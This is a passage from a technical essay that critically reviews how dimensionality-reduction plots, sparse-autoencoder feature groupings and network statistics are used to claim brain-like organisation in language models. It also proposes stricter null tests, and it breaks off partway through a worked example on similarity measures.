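Biologists have had this argument about single-cell experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. The standard figure is a t-SNE or UMAP plot with one dot per cell. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in such plots with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30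 neighbours. They also picked out small sets of cells that were equally spaced within each set, with small spacing in some sets and large spacing in others. In the UMAP plot, the tightly spaced sets looked just like the widely spaced ones.

The plots could also lead researchers to a conclusion that the full data contradict. Chari and Pachter merged two data sets on pancreatic cells using two rival methods. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to mix them thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

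They trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells into any outline they chose while preserving distances as well as it could. Their most famous plot, an elephant, did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP at preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. They concluded that such plots are arbitrary and that biologists should stop using them to explore data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those numbers but objected to the choice of measures, both of which concern distances, and added others. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, between 15 and 40 percent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were the same as in the full data, against less than 5 percent for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. When they guessed a cell's type from its neighbours in the plot, they were right more than 90 percent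 of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62 percent with the other two. So t-SNE and UMAP lose most of the exact neighbours, but the replacements usually come from the same part of the data. The cell types came from earlier cluster analyses, which could have favoured methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells of known type and got the same outcome.

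Chari and Pachter's critics are right about the elephant-shaped picture: one that keeps cell types apart is less arbitrary than one that mixes them. They explicitly did not address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper, including the misleading comparison of merging methods. Both sides agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances and are unfit for quantitative analysis, but they disagree about whether the plots are useful for getting ideas.

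In the reply, cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original gene space. Lause and colleagues attribute this to the original distances, which become uninformative in so many dimensions, but it is also what one would expect if t-SNE exaggerates clusters. The two explanations are related, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and adding a constant does not affect t-SNE. A sharp cluster may therefore be a real group that noise had hidden or a trivial difference that the method has magnified, and the two look the same in the plot.

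### Starting layouts and torn maps

t-SNE and UMAP each minimise a loss with many local minima, so the final picture depends on where the points start. Kobak and Linderman showed this with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both recovered the circle when they started from a rough map of the data, made with principal components for t-SNE and Laplacian eigenmaps for UMAP. Laplacian eigenmaps is a method that uses the network of nearest neighbours.

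The circle was a warm-up for a dispute over whether UMAP preserves the large-scale arrangement of data better than t-SNE. An earlier comparison had said so, but its t-SNE runs started at random and its UMAP runs didn't. Kobak and Linderman tried both methods with both kinds of start. These are their correlations for an atlas of human T cells:

| Method and start | Distances on the page against distances in the data | Layout of a subsample against layout of the full data |
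|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| t-SNE, principal components | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The starting layout accounts for nearly all of the difference. The last column also shows that a reproducible layout is not necessarily accurate. With an informed start, the layout came out almost the same every time, yet its distances matched the data only moderately. On another of their data sets, an atlas of mouse cells, no version scored above 0.30 for distances. Kobak and Berens (2019) point out in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* that with a random start, the arrangement of the clusters often depends strongly on the random seed. Two clusters may therefore be neighbours in such a plot only by chance, and another run could separate them.

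Even with a good starting layout, a t-SNE plot can split continuous data into separate clusters. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) held a finished t-SNE plot fixed, added one new data point and calculated where it would appear. Their data came from two overlapping clouds, and they moved the new point in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 percent of the way along, its position on the plot jumped from one cluster to the other without ever falling in the gap between them. Points in the overlap therefore ended up at the edge of one cluster or the other, and the plot showed two clean groups.

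The same thing happened with features that a neural network had computed from photographs. Images that the network could not classify with confidence appeared inside well-defined clusters. The network had never been trained on pictures of textures, but when these were added, some of them blended into the clusters for deer, trucks and cars.

A second kind of tear comes from low perplexity. With too few neighbours per point, the loss has so many local minima that points get stuck in them and form little clusters at random places, even in data with no clusters. Liu and colleagues offer a score for each kind of tear. One measures how far a point moves in the picture when its data change moderately, and the other measures how sensitive its position is to a minute change. As the perplexity rises, the second score drops steeply and then levels off, and they advise against using a perplexity below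 the point where it levels off. A very high perplexity can merge distinct groups.

### Waves and horseshoes from principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is simpler. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA plot shows the data's coordinates along two of these directions. The plot is a linear projection, like a shadow, so it can't split one continuous cloud of points in two. But PCA produces its own artifact when data are smooth or ordered.

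The clearest account comes from Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008). In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, they used 669 votes of the US House of Representatives in 2005 to measure how often each pair of 401 members disagreed. They then applied multidimensional scaling, a method for finding a layout that reproduces given distances. For ordinary straight-line distances, this amounts to PCA. The members fell on two horseshoe-shaped curves, one for each party.

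The horseshoe comes from how the analysis measured distance, not from American politics. It replaced the disagreement $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which leaves small disagreements almost unchanged but shrinks large ones. For example, if three people, A, B and C, are spaced one unit apart on a line, A and C are 2 apart. If the measure understates that distance as 1.5, the three no longer fit on a line and instead form a triangle with an angle of about 97 degrees at B. With hundreds of people in a row, every long distance is understated, so the whole line bends into a curve.

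Diaconis and colleagues worked out the coordinates for an evenly spaced row. The first is close to half a sine wave, which rises steadily from one end of the row to the other, and the second is close to a full cosine wave, which peaks in the middle. Plotted against each other, they make a horseshoe. The order along the curve is real, and in the House it largely agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member was. The bend adds no information beyond that order, but someone who didn't know this might conclude that the two extremes of a party have something in common that the middle lacks.

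A similar problem arises in genetics, where the order is geographical. Populations that live close together tend to have similar gene frequencies. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explain that this similarity alone produces periodic shapes in maps of principal components, which make it harder to infer past migrations from the maps. In neuroscience, Shinn has similarly warned about components that look meaningful. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, add that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical properties, which needn't match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

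Drift in time has the same effect, even if it leads nowhere. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, considered a point that takes $n$ random steps in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions. The steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so the walk never has a preferred direction. Yet for large $n$ the variance along component $k$ is close to $n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of the total that component $k$ explains is

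$$\rho_k = \frac{n^2/(\pi^2k^2)}{\sum_m n^2/(\pi^2m^2)} = \frac{1/k^2}{\pi^2/6} = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

When pure noise accumulates over time, the first principal component captures 61 percent of its variance, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. The first two components, out of thousands, capture 76 percent. Researchers often take a figure like that as proof that a system is "low-dimensional".

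The shape is equally misleading. At step $t$, the walk's coordinate on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. If $\theta=\pi t/n$, the first coordinate is proportional to $\cos\theta$ and the second to $\cos 2\theta$, which equals $2\cos^2\theta-1$. The second is therefore a quadratic function of the first, and the plot is a parabola. A walk with no goal appears to head in one direction, turn and come back on the other side. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the shapes with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also looked at the weights of real networks during training. Other researchers had noticed that two components explain most of the weights' movement, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the distribution of variances resembled that of a random walk with drift.

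Brain recordings are exposed to this whenever successive measurements resemble each other. The slow fMRI signal is an obvious candidate.

A set of nearly perpendicular features gives the opposite result. If $n$ directions of length one are exactly perpendicular, their variance is spread equally over $n-1$ dimensions, so two components explain only $2/(n-1)$ of it, or 0.2 percent for 1,000 features. The percentage explained is therefore worth reporting with any PCA plot, because a tiny percentage means that the plot omits nearly all of the variance. A large percentage is not in itself evidence of structure.

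### Checks that separate a finding from an artifact

The most important check is to test the claim in the original space. If features for code and for mathematics seem to form a group in the plot, the cosines between them should be higher than their cosines with other features. Running a clustering algorithm and finding that its clusters look compact in the plot is not independent confirmation, because, as Chari and Pachter point out, common software builds both the clusters and the plot from the same network of nearest neighbours. In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) argue that clustering can distort data even more than a plot does, because it forces every point into a discrete group.

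Rerunning the plot with different seeds, starting layouts and perplexities takes little effort, and a cluster that appears in only some of the runs doesn't need explaining. Stability is weaker evidence, because an artefact can also be stable. PCA produces the same horseshoe every time, and t-SNE with an informed starting layout repeats the same errors.

A matched null model deals with such artifacts if the null data go through the same procedure as the real data. For a claim about clusters of features, the null might be a single cloud that matches the real data in number of points and in spread along every direction. For a claim about a path through time, it should be a set of signals that drift as smoothly as the real ones but independently of one another. Shuffling each signal separately would be a mistake because it removes the smoothness, so the shuffled data would show no horseshoe and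 the real data would look remarkable by comparison. Arcaro and Livingstone avoided this mistake by using smooth simulated data in their study of infant monkeys.

Finally, researchers should decide which relationships to test before they look at a plot. Ten kinds of text make 45 pairs, any of which might sit close together by chance. If none of the pairs is truly related, testing each at the usual 5 percent level will still produce about two significant results on average. Someone who tests only the most striking pair in the plot has still made 45 comparisons, because they chose that pair from all 45. de Bodt and colleagues defend plots as a source of hypotheses, provided that a separate, confirmatory analysis follows. For model features, that could mean spotting a group in one dictionary and testing for it in a dictionary trained on a different model.

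## Groups of model features that fire together: lobes, parcels and networks

To test the code-and-mathematics lobe that appeared in their plot, Li and colleagues grouped the same features twice, once by when the features fire and once by where their directions point, and checked whether the two groupings agreed.

### From co-firing to lobes

They used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and a ready-made autoencoder for layer 12, near the middle of the model. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model in blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. For each block, they recorded which of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features fired with a strength above 1. Two features co-occur if both fire somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens. The measure therefore depends more on what a passage is about than on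 any one word in it.

The next step turns these counts into a similarity for each pair of features. Li and colleagues tried five formulas, and the phi coefficient gave the closest match with the features' directions:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{\text{both}}\,n_{\text{neither}}-n_{\text{first}}\,n_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt{N_1\,(N-N_1)\,N_2\,(N-N_2)}}$$

The numerator uses the counts of blocks in which both features fire, neither fires, only the first fires, and only the second fires. Under the root, $N$ is the total number of blocks, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of blocks in which the first and second features fire, whether or not the other does. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros.

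Suppose there are 1,000 blocks, each feature fires in 100 of them, and both fire in 50. Each then fires alone in 50 blocks, and neither fires in 850:

$$\phi=\frac{50\times 850-50\times 50}{\sqrt{100\times 900\times 100\times 900}}=\frac{40{,}000}{90{,}000}\approx 0.44$$

If the two features were unrelated, they would share about 10 blocks, and phi would be 0. Not all of the five formulas correct for frequency this way. For example, a feature that fires in 900 of the 1,000 blocks and an unrelated one that fires in 100 will share about 90 blocks by chance. The overlap coefficient divides the shared blocks by the rarer feature's total, so it is 0.9 for this pair, while phi is still 0.

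Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm returns that many whatever the data look like. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for chat and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues labelled the groups afterwards, using another 10,000 documents, by counting which group had the largest share of its features firing in each type of document. A code-and-mathematics group appeared with all five formulas.

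The co-firing grouping doesn't use the features' directions. For the other grouping, they ran the same algorithm on the cosines between decoder directions. They measured agreement between the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a feature's co-firing group from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back.

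### What 954 standard deviations measure

Li and colleagues compared each score with its own null model. For the mutual information, they shuffled the cosine cluster labels, and for the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random ones. The real scores were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these nulls, respectively, which they took as clear proof that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

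The nulls do exclude the hypothesis that a feature's direction has nothing to do with when it fires. But a number of standard deviations mixes the strength of a relationship with the amount of data, and 16,000 features are a lot of data. Suppose that each grouping splits $n = 16{,}384$ features into two equal halves, and let $I$ be the mutual information between them. If the groupings are unrelated, $2nI$ has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt 2$. A result of 954 standard deviations then means

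$$\frac{2nI-1}{\sqrt 2}=954 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I\approx 0.041$$

The maximum for two equal halves is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so this is 6 percent of it. Two groupings would produce this value if they put 64 percent of the features in matching halves, when chance would give 50 percent. With four times as many features, the same 64 percent would give about 3,800 standard deviations. The real agreement may well be stronger than in this example. The mutual information and the classifier's accuracy measure its strength, and the number of standard deviations can't replace them because it also grows with the number of features.

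Li and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on clustering. They paired each feature with its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and found that these pairs had higher phi coefficients, a measure of co-firing, than random pairs. The effect was weaker in the model's first layer than in layer 12. So features with similar directions tend to fire together, and the question is what it takes to produce this relationship.

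It doesn't take much. Word vectors are lists of numbers that stand for words, and a method called GloVe learns them by making

$$w_i\cdot w_j+b_i+b_j\approx\log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ counts how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and the $b$ terms allow for how common each word is. "Theorem" and "lemma" often occur together, so their vectors get a large dot product. If someone grouped words by the passages they occur in, and again by the angles between their vectors, the two groupings should agree far better than shuffled labels would, because the training made the angles follow the co-occurrence. A table of word vectors would thus pass the lobe test, although it is only a lookup table and has no functions to divide among its parts.

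Even random directions might pass the classifier test under a fairer null. Li and colleagues replaced the features' directions with random ones but kept the original co-firing groups, which removes every connection between direction and firing. In a working autoencoder some connection is automatic, because a feature fires when the activation points roughly in its direction. For example, if activations on code and on prose differ mainly along one axis, and 16,000 random directions each act as a "feature" that fires whenever the activation lies close to it, then directions that happen to point towards the code end will fire together on code. Clustering by co-firing will put them in one group, and a linear classifier can separate that group from the rest using the directions alone. A better null would draw random directions, recompute when each one fires, and repeat the whole analysis.

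Li and colleagues say openly that they have not explained why the structure forms. A modest cause could be enough. Suppose that all activations on code contain some amount of a common vector $c$, and that each code feature absorbs a little of it, so that $d_i=p_i+0.5\,c$, where $c$ and the private parts $p_i$ have length one and are all perpendicular. Then any two code features have the cosine

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{0.25}{1.25}=0.2$$

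which is about ten times the typical chance value in a space of this size. One common direction that marks text as code would produce a lobe, whether or not the model processes code separately from everything else.

The usual theory of features, the superposition hypothesis, doesn't predict lobes. It says that a network represents more features than it has axes by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and relying on only a few being active at once. Early researchers expected features to spread as far apart as possible. Jake Mendel argued in a 2024 post, which Li and colleagues cite, that the hypothesis doesn't cover the geometry of features. An activation can be a sparse sum of features whether or not related features sit close together, so lobes need some further explanation. This makes them interesting to people who study language models, but it isn't evidence for or against a brain-like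 explanation.

### Would an untrained model have lobes?

A stricter null test keeps the text and the autoencoder but removes everything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* to examine the scores researchers use to judge autoencoders. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. For each of 100 sampled features, a language model wrote an explanation based on text where the feature fired, then used it to predict where the feature would fire in other text.

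In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones. They failed only in a control that fed the model new random noise for every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. The results were most similar in the large models. In the smallest, the explanations worked noticeably better for the trained version, in line with earlier results on one-layer transformers.

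Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, most features at every depth responded to one token or a few.

Features like these are enough to produce half of the lobe finding, the groups that fire together. A feature for the semicolon and a feature for the word "return" will both fire in blocks of code, so clustering by co-firing should find a code group in a random network too. It is harder to predict whether the features' directions would also be close. Random token vectors are nearly perpendicular, but attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into each position, which could give all code passages a shared component. Heap and colleagues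 weren't looking for lobes, but running the lobe test on their randomised models would show how much of the result comes from the text alone.

The groups also depend on which features the autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Only 30 percent of the 131,000 features learned from one layer of Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the learned features as a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

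Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They counted a feature as found again if another autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 percent of the features were found again in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 percent in 5 percent of them or fewer. More training reduced the instability, but about 8 percent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Stability also depended on the type of autoencoder. The Gemma autoencoders behind the lobe claim are of the JumpReLU type, which had only 3 to 5 percent unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments.

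The unstable features hardly ever recur individually, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on a flat sheet of paper and still describe the same sheet. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen using artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly every time but divided the plane differently from run to run. A lobe could therefore be more reproducible than the features in it, which is a reason to study groups. Researchers could test this by looking for the same lobe in dictionaries trained with different seeds.

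Stability also helps distinguish trained models from random ones, which the explanation scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic explanations could still score highly. Researchers reporting groups of features could start by keeping only the stable ones.

The third of the harder nulls alters the autoencoder instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed all the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder, using the same layer of the same Gemma model as Li and colleagues. In a milder version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version came close to ordinary training on every standard score. It explained 79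 percent of the variance in the activations, against 85 percent for ordinary training, and its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90.

The milder version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in another direction that it has learned. If two features share that learned component, their cosine is about $0.6^2=0.36$, more than enough for a lobe. The strict version, in which the directions stay fixed, is a cleaner comparison and falls further short of ordinary training. It explained only 58 percent of the variance, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test that edits facts through the features, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary training. But it matched ordinary training (0.70 for both, in one comparison) at picking out a concept, such as a programming language or a news topic, with a single feature.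 Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any topic, so a feature that fires on code is weak evidence that the model has a component for code.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them frequent ones. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgement of the method itself. If autoencoders trained on real model activations miss rare features in the same way, a map of lobes built from their features shows mainly what is common in the text.

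### The 270 parcels of NeuroCogMap

NeuroCogMap divides a model into parcels by grouping features that respond alike. Sun and colleagues ran questions and answers from many benchmark datasets through Gemma-2-2b and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each sentence of the answers. They pooled the features from all 26 layers and discarded those that fired too rarely or too indiscriminately. They then put each remaining feature into the parcel whose average response profile it most resembled, with a small penalty for joining a parcel centred on distant layers. The method doesn't use the angles between decoder directions, so a parcel isn't a region of activation space, and Sun and colleagues call the parcels "non-spatial".

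To decide how many parcels to make, they tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and gave each a score:

$$C(k)=0.4\,G(k)+0.3\,Q(k)+0.3\,[1-R(k)]$$

$G$ measures how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in structureless data. $Q$ is the quality of the parcels' written descriptions, and $R$ is how much those descriptions repeat one another, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A language model wrote the descriptions, rated their quality and confirmed which ones overlapped, so 60 percent of the score depends on its judgement. The score was highest, at 0.771, with 270 parcels. The same procedure gave 270 parcels for a larger Gemma model and 240 for Llama-3.1-8B.

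The score is a reason to work with 270 parcels, but it doesn't show that the model has 270 parts, because some number between 10 and 300 had to score best. Sun and colleagues likewise say that they used the language model's ratings to choose a level of detail, not to validate the map. When they repeated the clustering with 16 combinations of settings, the parcels overlapped by 0.79 on average, where 1 means identical. All 16 runs started from the same autoencoders, so this doesn't show whether autoencoders trained with a different seed would produce similar parcels.

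Their main evidence that the parcels are coherent is that the texts that activate a parcel are more similar to each other than to the texts that activate other parcels. They used a text-embedding model to convert the ten sentences that activated each parcel most into vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.638 within a parcel and 0.433 between parcels. The reported test statistic, 36,585, equals $270\times 271/2$, the largest value possible for 270 pairs, so the similarity was higher within than between for every parcel.

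The test behind that perfect record was undemanding. The algorithm groups features because they fire on the same sentences, so a parcel's top sentences ought to resemble one another. The same would probably hold for parcels from a randomised model, where features that respond to the same few words would pick out similar sentences. In a more demanding test, a language model had to predict, from the descriptions alone, which parcels would be most active on new examples. Its predictions beat those from random clusters, single neurons and keywords. The correlations were modest in the two models for which Sun and colleagues give figures: 0.21 for the larger Gemma, against 0.15 for the best alternative, and 0.27 for Llama, against 0.17.

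Sun and colleagues also tested whether intervening on parcels changes what the model does. When they added the decoder directions of a parcel's features to the residual stream while the model was answering, the answers shifted towards the parcel's description. For each example they could count the strongest effect among several intervention strengths, and they left out examples in which the text didn't change. Both choices raise the success rate. They also suppressed parcels that they had linked to a particular ability. In Llama, suppressing the parcels with the strongest links lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.08, compared with 0.17 for unrelated parcels. They had chosen the links partly by intervention effects, so some of that difference comes from the selection.

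Boosting up to three parcels and suppressing up to three others raised the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset that Gemma-2-2b refused from 38.3 to 98.6 percent. Gains elsewhere were smaller, and on questions about disability the intervention made the larger Gemma's answers slightly more biased. These experiments show that the parcels contain directions that affect behaviour, but not that the borders between parcels are in the right places. Testing the borders would require choosing the same number of features by the same contrast between good and bad answers, without regard to parcels, and checking whether steering works less well.

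Sun and colleagues tested whether different models have the same parcels. They paired parcels across three models, using a language model to judge how similar their descriptions were. On new sentences, the activity of one parcel in a pair predicted the activity of the other much better than a random partner did. This is sound evidence that parcels with matching descriptions have matching activity. But it doesn't show that the models are organised alike, because two models that learned from similar text will both have features that respond to the names of countries, however differently they are organised. Matched parcels also tended to have the same function, but this is weaker evidence because they were paired by similarity of function.

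The claim about the brain rests on recordings of eight people who listened to long autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner. Sun and colleagues fitted encoding models on most of the stories and tested them on one that they had held back. They averaged the correlation between predicted and actual signal over ten areas of cortex involved in language:

| Predictor | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Word rate | 0.123 |
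| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.158 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.219 |
| Gemma-2-2b hidden states, two versions | 0.361 and 0.367 |
| 270 parcels | 0.407 |

The comparison with the hidden states matters most, since both predictors come from the same model. The parcels did better by 0.04, with 270 numbers per time point instead of 2,304. They may capture something about how the cortex divides its work, but the gain could also arise because a regression with limited data does better with fewer predictors, or because averaging over many features removes noise. Testing 270 random groups of the same features, or 270 principal components of the hidden states, would separate these explanations, but the baselines include neither. In a second fMRI dataset, in which people made a series of choices, the advantage over hidden states was only about 0.01.

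### Modules, hubs and small worlds

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) group individual neurons instead of features. They place a drawing of brain modules beside their drawing of a model's modules. Their algorithm uses the activations of Qwen2.5 models on many text samples to divide the neurons and samples into modules at the same time. It looks for the division that maximises the product of the neurons' average activity on samples in their own module and a score for how even the modules are in size.

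Every neuron has to belong to exactly one module, so the algorithm would return separate modules even if the model had none. With five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, the division scored 56.9, against 34.6 for the best of the standard clustering methods. But the score is the very quantity that the new algorithm maximises and the others don't. Yu and colleagues also report that their modules carry more information about topics and are more useful in later tasks, which is better evidence that the method works as a clustering method. To find out whether there are modules to discover, one could shuffle each neuron's activations across the samples and run the algorithm again. (Groups that researchers find by task and then test by ablation, like those of Han and colleagues, don't depend on clustering in this way.)

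Deng and Jin make a more explicit comparison with the cortex in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*. A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system. They studied two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and took 16,384 features per layer from transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward layer's computation. For each layer, they built a network with features as nodes and links that reflect which features are active together in a million tokens of educational web text. They then analysed these networks with the standard tools of network neuroscience.

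Deng and Jin report that both models reproduce four classical properties of cortical networks, at similar values. The networks are small-world, meaning that a node's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and any two nodes are only a few steps apart. They divide into communities with many links inside and few between. They have scale-free hubs, a few nodes with far more links than the rest, and the number of nodes with a given number of links falls as a power of that number. As in the brain, the pattern of connections also differs from the pattern of joint activity. The hubs and communities had recognisable meanings. Deng and Jin conclude that learning to predict web text leads a model to develop an organisation that quantitatively parallels the cortex.

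Small-world structure is poor evidence of kinship with the brain. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, who defined it in 1998, found it in a worm's nervous system, but also in a power grid and in a network of film actors. In networks built from correlations, part of it comes from arithmetic. If feature A correlates with B, and B with C, the correlation between A and C can't take just any value:

$$r_{AC}\;\geq\; r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

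If the correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.8, the correlation between A and C is at least $0.64-0.36=0.28$. With weaker correlations this minimum drops below zero, but A and C will still tend to be related through B. In a random network, links from A to B and from B to C don't make a link from A to C more likely. Correlation networks therefore contain more triangles than the random networks researchers usually compare them to, and the small-world measure counts triangles as clustering. Andrew Zalesky and colleagues raised this problem for brain networks in 2012, and in 2016 David Papo and colleagues warned neuroscientists more generally against reading too much into small-world results. Both criticisms apply to the cortical networks in the comparison as well as to the model.

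A feature can become a hub just because it fires often. In a million tokens, two unrelated features that each fire on 1 percent of tokens will coincide about 100 times, while two that each fire on 0.01 percent will almost never coincide (0.01 times on average). If a link stands for a certain number of shared tokens, the most frequent features become hubs even if they have no special role. Some measures of co-firing, such as phi, correct for this. Word frequencies are very unequal, so a network of features that respond to words should have a long tail of very well-connected nodes. A long tail doesn't by itself make a network scale-free. When Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks from many fields in 2019, they found strong evidence of scale-free structure in only about 4 percent, and for most of the networks another skewed distribution, the log-normal, fitted as well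 or better.

The similar values are also hard to interpret because network measures change with the number of nodes and the density of links. A typical map of human cortex has a few hundred regions, while each of these layers has 16,384 features, and in both cases researchers decide how strong a correlation must be to count as a link. Three comparisons would make the parallel more informative. The first is a network of words that occur together in the same web text, built without a model. The second is a Gemma 3 with randomised weights. The third is the real features with their firing times shifted at random, which preserves how often each one fires but not which ones fire together. If the word network also has small-world structure, communities and hubs with recognisable meanings, the text is the most likely source of these properties in the model.

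## What similarity measures detect and what they ignore

Statistics such as small-worldness describe a model and a brain separately. Comparing the two directly is difficult because nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which voxel. Researchers usually get around this by giving both systems the same stimuli, such as a list of sentences, and comparing their representational geometries.

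### Three scores for comparing geometries

Let the matrix $X$ hold one system's responses, with a row for each of $n$ stimuli and a column for each unit or voxel. Let $Y$ hold the other system's responses to the same stimuli in the same order.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures the distance between the rows for each pair of stimuli, first in $X$ and then in $Y$. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. With 627 sentences, each list has $627\times 626/2=196{,}251$ entries.

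Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019. In its usual linear form, one subtracts the mean from every column and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal, and $K_X=XX^{\mathsf T}$ is the table of dot products between stimuli. CKA is the cosine between the two tables and runs from 0 to 1.

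Procrustes distance measures how well one cloud of points can be laid on top of the other. After centring both matrices and scaling each to a total size of 1, one looks for the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

A distance of 0 means that the clouds have the same shape. (If one system has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference.)

All three scores ignore the order of the units, since reordering the columns changes no distance or dot product between stimuli. They also ignore an overall change of scale, which cancels in RSA's correlation and in CKA's denominator, and which Procrustes removes at the start. And they ignore rotation. If $Q$ is a rotation, then $QQ^{\mathsf T}=I$, so

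$$(XQ)(XQ)^{\mathsf T}=XQQ^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}=XX^{\mathsf T}$$

and the table of dot products stays the same. RSA has an exception here. Many studies replace the distance between two rows with one minus their correlation, which subtracts each row's average over units, and a rotation can change that average.

### Two features turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a model has two units. Unit $a$ is +1 for computer code and −1 for prose, and unit $b$ is +1 for French and −1 for English. All four combinations are equally common, so the two features are independent. A second model blends them:

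$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}$$

The four kinds of text form a square in both models, and the second square is the first one turned by 45 degrees. For any two texts, with $\Delta$ for the difference between them,

$$(\Delta u)^2+(\Delta v)^2=\tfrac12(\Delta a+\Delta b)^2+\tfrac12(\Delta b-\Delta a)^2=(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2$$

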